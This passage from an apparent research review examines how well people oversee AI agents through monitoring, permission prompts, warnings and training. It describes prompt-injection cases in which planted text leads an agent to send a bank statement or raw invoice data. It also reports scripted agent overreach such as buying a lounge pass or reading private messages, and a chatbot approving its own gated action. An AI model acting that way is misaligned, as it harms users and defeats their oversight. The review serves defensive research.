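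They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This meant they could avoid a trap without having seen it. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people also stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or ignored a preference such as a brand of toothpaste. This habit is sensible, but it only helps when the agent does something unexpected.

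### Silent errors and visible ones

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what people do when an agent does nothing visibly odd. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it contained an error that passed the automatic checks, and in the other two, the error made the checks fail and a comment pointed to the problem. Nobody had misled this agent, but as in the other experiments, participants had to realise that a finished-looking result was wrong.

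Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the agent had to add up customers' charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants ran a test that could expose the error, but in five of those they saw the result and did not realise what it meant.

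People seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty (participants fixed 8% of the errors in one and 75% in another), so the researchers call this result suggestive. Seeing their own results may have helped participants more. After three tasks, they learned how they had done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of that increase.

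Skill mattered here, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. The most likely reason is that finding a mistake in Python code requires knowing Python, which doesn't help a person notice that an email agent has deleted a message. If so, a lay user who reads a reply about her own roof may judge it better than any programmer could.

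People overlook errors in household tasks too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use a web agent. One task was to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, which only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a food order, when the basket held two.

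In a follow-up study, people who had accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, another 12 participants found errors faster but were no more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. The groups were too small for the exact effect sizes to mean much, but the overconfidence matches what Dissanayake and colleagues found with programmers.

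### Task focus and automation bias

Researchers offer two main explanations for why people fail to notice. One is task focus, in which a person is too absorbed in finishing a job to notice signs of trouble. A HAT-Lab participant who missed the warnings said, "I was more focused on solving problems." The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces instead of seeking other evidence. A person may look straight at a wrong answer and accept it because the system gave it. Automation bias is closely related to complacency, in which people monitor a system less once it has worked well for a while.

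These ideas are much older than AI agents. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." When machines take over routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when the machine fails.

The alerts in HAT-Lab helped, but people still missed most of the attacks. This suggests that task focus is only part of the problem, because otherwise an interruption should have fixed most of it. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because an alert both breaks a person's concentration and warns her that the agent's output may be wrong, which should make her less inclined to defer to it.

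If automation bias were the main reason people missed attacks, those who trusted the agent less should have noticed more. For trust during a task, the noticing rate was indeed higher among people with low trust (23.2%) than among those with high trust (7.0%). But participants reported that trust on the same questionnaire as anything odd they had noticed, so noticing a problem may have lowered their trust. Trust measured before the tasks is better evidence, but the results are mixed. People who noticed at least one attack had started out slightly less trusting (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), yet noticing rates were almost identical for people with low and high initial trust, at 8.2% and 8.3%.

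The other experiments don't show whether task focus or complacency is the cause, because none of them varied attention and trust separately. People looked only at the item the agent had picked, which fits task focus, and were briefly more vigilant after a visible failure, which fits complacency. Neither explanation fits many of the programmers, who set out to check the code but did not know which check would expose the error. In the HAT-Lab email task, a person could have been attentive and sceptical and still found nothing, because the agent had deleted the evidence.

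To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to independently vary how demanding the work is and how reliable the agent has been so far. They would also need to include many tasks in which nothing is wrong and, when there is a problem, leave enough evidence on the screen for a careful person to find it.

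## Do permission prompts stop harmful actions?

A permission prompt makes oversight easier by pausing the agent and showing the user a single action before it happens, so she doesn't have to search a log afterwards for what went wrong. But she still has to recognise a bad request in the few seconds before she clicks, possibly after approving dozens of harmless ones.

### What programmers approve

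Most of the large-scale figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. When Claude Code instead presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The rise since March could mean that users became less careful or that the agent began making more sensible requests. The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything, but a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design rather than because she thinks it is unsafe.

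The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see, and many people turn some or all of them off. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In all, 62% had either bypassed all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported earlier Anthropic data in which new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience.

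### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested whether people would catch a harmful request by paying 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to the prompts.

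The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). The automated review in Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the automated review would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably contributed, but it can't explain most of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned testers to see the command early or late. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have included more people who click through prompts quickly and were less careful from the beginning.

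The setting probably made people look worse than they would be at home. The testers had none of their own files at risk and wanted to finish a coding task. They could also reasonably assume that whoever set up the computer would prevent anything terrible from happening on it, much as the people who downloaded a PDF despite a warning may have trusted the researchers who gave it to them. But a caption on Anthropic's chart, which Willison reproduced, calls the testers "paid developers". If so, they should have been better than lay users at reading a command.

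Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making automated review the default in Claude Code. The company chose what to compare, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. It did not report how often automated review would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. Its March report did include such a figure, 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. Anthropic was also more modest about the benefits in that report. Automated review had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action by hand. The August study doesn't contradict this, because few of its testers seem to have checked carefully. Willison accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

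### Approval fatigue

Researchers call it approval fatigue when people approve prompts without examining them because there are so many. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their replies to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in its reply that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

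In a survey of programmers by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Some said they look at only one part, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). One interviewee complained that an agent that needs a click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster. But 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

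Some people stop checking because they trust the system, not because they are tired. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their programming experiment, and one said that she checked the system's work at first but stopped once she knew it was doing a good job. This is sensible with a colleague but works less well with an agent, because even after fifty good actions she can predict little about what it will do when it reads a planted instruction in the next file.

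If people's attention runs out, asking them about every action could be less safe than asking selectively. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An automated guard scored 125 coding actions for risk and either allowed each one or sent it to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among many dull ones.

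No people took part in the simulation, and its result follows from how Turan assumed attention declines. Anthropic's figures suggest that Turan overestimated how well people catch dangerous actions. Turan's simulated reviewer still caught 20% of them when completely exhausted, more than the real testers caught when they were fresh. If people catch so few even when fresh, fewer prompts will save them time but may not make them much safer.

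### An agent supervised by people outside software

Lay users may respond differently, particularly if they understand what the prompt is about. The main evidence on this is Yan's experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Yan recruited them in the United States in August 2026 through an online research service and paid each $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

In the simulated day, the assistant organized the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 scripted actions were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven were overreach.

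The participants used one of three designs:

- **Approve each action.** These 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A model had sorted the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Own rules.** Before the day began, these 35 people set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They could choose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five of the necessary actions belonged to none of these categories and ran automatically.

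The prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the assistant's overreach, compared with 53.9% for people with automated review and 39.6% for people with their own rules. In Yan's analysis, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action, and this difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The 14.5-point difference between own rules and automated review was not significant after the correction. The assistant still completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design.

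The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Action outside the task | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
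| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Approving some of these was not clearly a mistake. Many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight, even if they hadn't asked for one. Excluding the call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the order of the three designs stays the same.

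Unlike the kind Anthropic tested, the automated review in this experiment could only allow an action or refer it to the user, so Yan's middle figure doesn't measure how well a model stops overreach. It does allow a rough check on whether people choose better when they see fewer prompts. This group saw ten prompts and blocked slightly less than the first group, which saw 18, so there is no sign that the shorter list helped. But 18 prompts in one sitting is hardly enough to tire anyone, and fewer prompts might matter more after a month.

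### Why "Ask me first" protected so little

People who write their own rules may not be better protected, because a rule settles a decision in advance only if it allows or forbids the action, and most of the participants' rules did neither. The 35 participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for ten. Sixteen participants chose "Ask me first" for all four categories.

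The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "Never" rules blocked 31, and their "Do it automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced prompts, which left participants to decide most cases themselves. They approved 133, so 148 of the 245 actions went through.

The people who set rules also said yes to the same prompts more often than the other groups did, and the reason is less clear. It may be partly that someone who chose "Never" for private information never saw a prompt about her messages, so the people who did see one were probably more willing to agree. But this can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't change the share of all actions that got through. Across all 245 actions, including those the rules blocked, 60% got through, compared with 40% for people who approved each action. Perhaps setting rules made participants feel they had already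 dealt with the risk, but this is a guess because Yan did not collect their reasons.

"Ask me first" was often a reasonable choice. For spending, "Never" would have blocked the $35 ride to the airport, which the task required, as well as the lounge pass, which it did not. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information. Both actions there were overreach, so "Never" would not have blocked anything the task required, yet only ten of the 35 people chose it. When they set the rule, they couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach, and someone planning a trip might want an assistant to look something up in her messages.

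Unlike the surveys of what people say they would share, the experiment also compared people's stated limits with their later decisions. Before the simulated day, participants judged similar actions in the abstract. During the day, participants in the own-rules group saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions of a kind they themselves had answered "Never" to. They approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Lay users therefore sometimes agree to cross a limit they have stated, at least when the messages and bank account are imaginary.

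The main weakness of the study is that nobody could lose money or data, and someone clicking through a story has less reason to refuse than someone looking at her own bank account. Yan also worked alone, without a second researcher to question which actions counted as overreach. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for the own-rules group only, because it had fallen behind. Among the first 94 usable participants, only 16 of whom had their own rules, the gap between own rules and approving each action was even larger, at 25 percentage points, so the later recruits don't seem to have produced the result. The designs also differed in several ways at once, and rules about narrower things than "spend money" might have worked better.

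Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs. Those with their own rules felt about as much in control as the others, although they had stopped less of the overreach.

### What the percentages add up to

In Yan's simulated day, seven of the agent's 18 actions overreached. On average, 2.8 of the seven (about 40%) got through when people approved each action, 3.2 (46%) with automated review and 4.2 (60%) with the participants' own rules. A real agent would presumably overreach much less often, so the percentages are more useful than the counts.

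The 13.6% catch rate is harder to picture because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and a user answers 50 prompts a day. After 100 days, she has answered 5,000 prompts, five of them dangerous. The table shows what happens to those five at the different catch rates in Anthropic's study, assuming each catch is independent.

| Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped, on average | Dangerous actions that get through | Chance of missing all five |
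|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (testers, early in a session) | 0.9 | 4.1 | 39% |
| 13.6% (testers, overall) | 0.7 | 4.3 | 48% |
| 5% (testers, after 50 or more prompts) | 0.3 | 4.7 | 77% |
| 89% (automated review) | 4.4 | 0.6 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

The independence assumption favors the automated review, because a model that misses one dangerous command may well miss similar ones.

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the user catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, she would answer about 7,350 prompts for every dangerous action she stopped (1,000 divided by 0.136). Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when they approved each action, and at that speed stopping one dangerous action would take about 16 hours. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, it would take a little over an hour and a half. Sixteen hours is far too long to spend preventing a misfiled receipt, but it might be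 worth it to keep a bank statement from a criminal.

### What a prompt has to say

Yan's participants refused 59.6% of the overreach when asked about each action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. For example, overreach made up more than a third of the requests in Yan's study, so people had more reason to be wary. But the wording probably matters. Yan's prompts named a consequence, such as reading private messages, whereas the testers had to work out the consequence from a command. Of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports of agents misusing files, 31 involved prompts that showed commands but not their effects on files.

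*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the content of permission prompts. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

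The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
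| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's restriction, then stated in a sentence or two that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it. It did not tell people whether to refuse. People who saw more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests, but it is uncertain whether arranging the information well helped, because with only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two versions could be chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two versions, so arranging the facts brought no improvement.

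Better prompts also take longer to read. At 50 prompts a day, the first version would take about 14 minutes and the last about 28. Few people would spend that long each day on routine file moves, and the volunteers had to read only 12 prompts, half of them for bad requests.

Another approach is to change the choices a prompt offers. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that replaces the usual "Allow once" and "Always allow" with choices that have limits. If the agent wants to search a sales folder, for example, the user can allow searches in that folder from then on. A later search of the user's whole home folder would bring up a new prompt, whereas an ordinary "Always allow" for the search tool would let it through.

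Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, each of whom did three tasks with it and three with ordinary prompts. Participants chose "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, where that option came with a limit, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts, where it had no limit. Their earlier choices then covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so those actions needed no prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

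We can't learn much about lay users from these participants, whom Li and colleagues recruited through university departments and LinkedIn. Nine used AI agents at least once a day. Before the test, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" just to make prompts go away. More importantly, the published results show which options people picked but not how often they refused a harmful action when the new prompt appeared, and a second prompt protects only people who read it. The study is decent evidence that people will accept limits that are easy to choose, but weak evidence that people end up safer.

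Still, ConLeash suggests a way around the problem with Yan's rules. Someone setting a general rule for "access private information" has to imagine every future case, and so chooses to be asked. It is easier to decide how far a permission should go when looking at one request for one folder. ConLeash users could also type their own rules, and the system correctly enforced 45 of 48. The three failures came from vague rules, such as "don't touch my photos", which a lay user might think were clear.

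A prompt asking whether Gmail may send a message to the roofer would be nearly useless to the woman with the Downloads folder, because she wants the message sent and the address is correct. To decide well, she would have to see that her bank statement is attached, that she had asked only for a reply, and that nobody can recall the email once it is sent. If the prompt has an option to remember her answer, it should also show what the saved answer covers and how long it lasts. Michael and Roesner found in mid-2026 that Claude Cowork did not let users revoke a folder permission during a session, and that reopened sessions kept the permission.

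The facts in a permission prompt should not come from the agent's own account. A planted instruction that gets an agent to attach a bank statement could also get it to describe the attachment as a receipt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that human approval is meaningful only if the person can independently see what the agent is doing. In Hossain and colleagues' design, separate software records which files the agent used, and the prompt draws on that record.

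The timing of prompts also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared prompts at intermediate steps with a single confirmation at the end, in tasks such as filling a shopping cart, where the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred the intermediate prompts. Someone who sees only the finished cart may not know that anything is missing, though the participants' preference doesn't prove that intermediate prompts are safer.

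### When asking is worth it

The best argument for prompts is that users have information that no model has. In Yan's experiment, lay users who approved each action stopped more than half of the overreach, all of which would have gone ahead without any prompts or rules. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people supervising an agent avoided manipulative designs more often on most sites than people working alone, largely because they ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected. Automated review can miss a user's personal limits. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, Claude Code's automated review stopped only 6 of the 291 actions that, by their definition, went beyond what the user had agreed to. They accept that the review was designed to catch commands that are dangerous in themselves. It can therefore miss an ordinary command, such as deleting a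 folder, when only the owner may know that it is the wrong folder.

However, frequent, technical prompts are a poor defence, and they have drawbacks even when people ignore them. They lead some users to switch off checking altogether, as the owners did in 80 of the 290 reports. They can also make users think they have more control than the software gives them. Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and watched the chatbot approve the creation of an email draft by itself. A person who clicks "Allow" may also seem to have agreed to whatever follows, even if the prompt gave her no fair chance to understand it.

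The evidence therefore favours a small number of prompts, in plain language, for actions that are hard to reverse and that the user can judge well. Sending an email or paying a bill qualifies, but running a script mostly does not, because a lay user cannot tell a good script from a bad one. Even a good prompt will not stop all overreach. Yan's participants understood what a lounge pass was, yet about a third of those who approved each action bought one they had never asked for.

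## Which warnings, advice and training change behaviour?

Yan's prompts used plain language, and people still approved much of the overreach. Companies that make agents can also try stronger warnings, written advice and training. Researchers have hardly tested these on agent users, but they have tested them for many years on browser and email users.

### Browser warnings in everyday use

A browser shows a full-page warning when a site is on a list of pages that spread malicious programs or steal passwords. It shows an SSL warning when it can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings during ordinary browsing, not while completing a researcher's task. The data came from people who shared usage statistics with the makers of Chrome or Firefox.

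| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded these warnings most of the time, except for SSL warnings in Chrome. Laboratory studies had suggested that people heeded warnings much less often, probably partly because of the laboratory setting. In one earlier experiment that Akhawe and Felt discuss, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through an SSL warning.

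The warnings about malicious programs and phishing were almost always right, but SSL warnings often come from badly configured servers, which the browser usually can't distinguish from attacks. Chrome repeated the warning on every visit to a faulty site, while Firefox could remember that the user had accepted it. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and continues to another on nine visits. If Firefox remembers her choice, she clicks through 50% of her warnings there and 90% in Chrome, although she behaves the same way in both. The gap between the browsers' click-through rates therefore exaggerates the difference in their users' caution.

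Chrome users also showed signs of fatigue. They clicked through the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, they clicked through 57.4% of the time and took longer. They pressed "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, so if a permission prompt puts the name of an attachment behind a "Details" link, nearly everyone will probably miss it.

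### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write an SSL warning that people would understand. They removed the jargon, shortened the text and gave examples of what an attacker might steal, such as passwords or credit card details. Then they collected 7,537 survey answers about the new text and the texts of four existing browser warnings.

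The new text helped only a little. When asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, 49.2% of people correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" with the new text, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. The question had only two answers, so guessing would have done about as well. With every text, most people also overestimated how much data was at risk.

In a field experiment, the researchers showed different versions of the warning to people using test releases of Chrome. People heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time, the new text in the old layout 32.1% of the time, and the new text in a new layout 58.3% of the time. The new layout had a bright blue button for going back, and people had to click "Advanced" to find the link to the site. In other studies, extra steps like this one had raised compliance by 2% to 15%, so the extra click alone probably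 doesn't explain the improvement.

Google then gave everyone the new warning. The share of warnings people heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the increase.

However, Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings concerned real attacks, and some of the improvement must have come from people turning back from harmless sites. In a browser that usually does little harm, because people can use another site. But people who refuse a step their agent needs to take may not get their job done, so a layout that pushes them towards "No" helps only if most of the requests it appears on are bad.

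### Why warnings lose their effect

Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that people see repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured it with brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. It fell less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

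Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), tracked 15 people's eye movements and scanned their brains over five days. Attention to the warnings declined within each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it fell over the week. Participants saw 260 images a day in the scanner, most of them warnings, so we can infer little about how quickly attention declines in ordinary life.

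In a second, more realistic experiment by the same team, 102 students spent three weeks installing apps on their own phones from a store that the researchers secretly ran. They saw about five permission warnings each weekday. The researchers had told them not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had checked with a quiz that they knew the rule. Students whose warnings always looked the same obeyed the rule 87% of the time at first and 55% of the time after three weeks. For students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the figure fell from 87% to 76%.

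Habituation may not explain the whole decline. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, and nothing bad happened to students who installed those apps anyway, so they could have learned that the rule didn't matter much. But students in both groups could have learned this, so the 21-point difference between them is good evidence that a warning loses some of its effect by always looking the same.

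### Making people look at the detail that matters

Changing a warning's colour may make people notice it without directing them to anything useful. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to draw people's attention to the publisher's name in an installation dialog, which should decide whether they install the software. They paid people to review online games, one of which seemed to require new software from Microsoft. The dialog named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the o's. The participants did not know that the study was about security, and only 23% of them could program.

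In a separate experiment, people repeatedly dismissed the same dialog for minutes. Then one line in the dialog was replaced with one telling them they could press "No" and finish early. The last column of the table shows how many pressed "No" the first time they saw the new line.

| Dialog | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Acted at once on the changed line |
|---|---|---|---|
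| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Small pop-up asking people to look at the important line | 68% | 55% | Not tested |
| Important line in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a short wait | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| User has to type out the important line | 60% | 32% | 73% |

The false name made almost no difference with the ordinary dialog. Yellow lettering worked fairly well when it was new but was nearly useless after many repetitions. Making people wait or type worked in both experiments.

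Noticing a false name did not always stop people from installing the software. Of the 31 people who typed "Miicr0s0ft" and installed it anyway, 23 could pick the name from a list afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed a false name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A better dialog can't correct that belief unless it addresses what antivirus software does.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an agent's permission prompt. When a game requested access to all files and folders on the computer, 41 of 81 people (51%) agreed, close to the 57% who agreed to a harmless request to store a cookie. When people had to type out the permission first, only 2 of 28 gave the game access to all their files. But only 7 of 30 accepted the cookie, so the typing may simply have put people off agreeing to either request. These groups were small, and most of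 the differences between designs could be due to chance.

The repetition experiment had no group that saw the dialog only a few times, so it couldn't show how much attention people had lost. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), added such groups. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third of what it had been. With the two designs that made people interact with the changed text, repetition made no difference.

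Email programs usually put a phishing warning in a banner at the top of the message. In an online experiment with 701 people, Petelka, Zou and Schaub moved the warning next to the link (*Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, 2019). Fewer people clicked on phishing links than with a banner. The most effective version disabled the original link, so that people had to click on the full address inside the warning. The researchers did not put warnings on harmless links, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a design would stop people from clicking on those.

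*Anti-Phishing Warnings in Email Inboxes*, Petelka's own summary of this research, reports that a warning near the link also works better than a full-screen warning after the click, and that a short delay before the link becomes active can help. *Restricting the Link* (Petelka, Berens and colleagues, 2025) examines the delay and the disabled link in more detail.

*URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes software that makes people show they have understood a site's address before they visit it. They have to choose the right address from a list, highlight the site's registered name or type it out. Someone who sees "paypal" near the start of a false address and thinks she is going to PayPal will give the wrong answer, and she gets a warning only after that. The design is clever because her answer shows where she thinks she is going, which an ordinary warning can't detect.

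All of these designs depend on a line that reveals the danger. Making the woman type the roofer's address would not stop her bank statement from going out with the reply. Making her type the attachment's name might stop her if the file is called "bank_statement.pdf", but not if it is called "scan_0041.pdf".

### Two large trials of phishing training

Employers commonly send their staff harmless imitation phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain and colleagues (2022) tested this practice for 15 months with more than 14,000 employees of one company. The training did not make people more resistant and may have made them more likely to fall for later phishing emails. Warnings on suspicious emails helped, and short ones worked as well as detailed ones.

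*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health were sent ten imitation phishing emails over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails than other employees. Training given to employees after they clicked had a very small effect. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, gives the reduction as 1.7%, meaning percentage points, so training would prevent about 17 of every 1,000 people who receive a phishing email from falling for it.

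These two trials are the best available evidence on what security training does for ordinary people. They studied healthcare staff doing their real jobs, who are more like lay users than most participants in the agent experiments.

The effect was small partly because most people barely looked at the training. According to HR Dive, about 75% of the employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging with it. The content of the email also mattered far more than the training, which made a difference of only 1.7 points. UC San Diego Today's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reported that 1.82% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

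Training also supplies knowledge, which may not be what people lack. Wash's interviews suggested that people notice odd things in an email but don't think of phishing, and *URL Inspection Tasks* likewise identifies inattention, rather than a lack of education, as a key factor in successful attacks. A later study by Lain and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training worked mainly by periodically reminding employees of the threat, and that they rarely read the material. If so, a trial that sends imitation phishing emails to everyone will find little difference between trained and untrained employees, because the untrained ones get most of the reminders too.

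People can learn to recognise phishing when they pay attention. *Embedding Training Within Warnings Improves Skills of Identifying Phishing Webpages* found a benefit from putting the lesson inside the warning, where people see it when it is relevant. But recognising a false page in a test is easier than remembering to check for one when busy.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Everyone who follows the advice spends time and effort on it, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Herley estimated that if internet users spent even a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, that time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from phishing. Security experts overlook users' time because they don't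 have to spend it themselves.

The argument works well against advice that people have to follow every day, but much less well against advice that takes a few minutes once. Automatic backups, for example, are set up once and protect against a broken disk and a stolen laptop as well as an agent's mistakes. The experts in the survey quoted earlier often relied on such measures.

Agents also change the losses in Herley's calculation. A bank may refund a customer whose card details are stolen, but nobody can replace a lost folder of family photos. That makes precautions more worthwhile, though some still take too much time. Watching an agent for ten minutes a day takes about 61 hours a year, while moving the roofer's invoice into its own folder takes less than a minute.

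### What companies and researchers tell agent users

When Anthropic launched Cowork, it told people not to give the agent access to sensitive files such as financial documents, which takes one decision. It also told them to monitor the agent for signs of prompt injection, an ongoing task that Willison called unfair to ask of non-programmers.

The current advice, to watch for unexpected patterns, is an improvement because people can follow it without knowing what prompt injection is, but they still have to keep watching. Later experiments support Willison's objection. In HAT-Lab, people who saw only an opening disclaimer missed more than 90% of the problems. Anthropic is right to tell people about the risk, but there is little reason to think the advice protects many of them.

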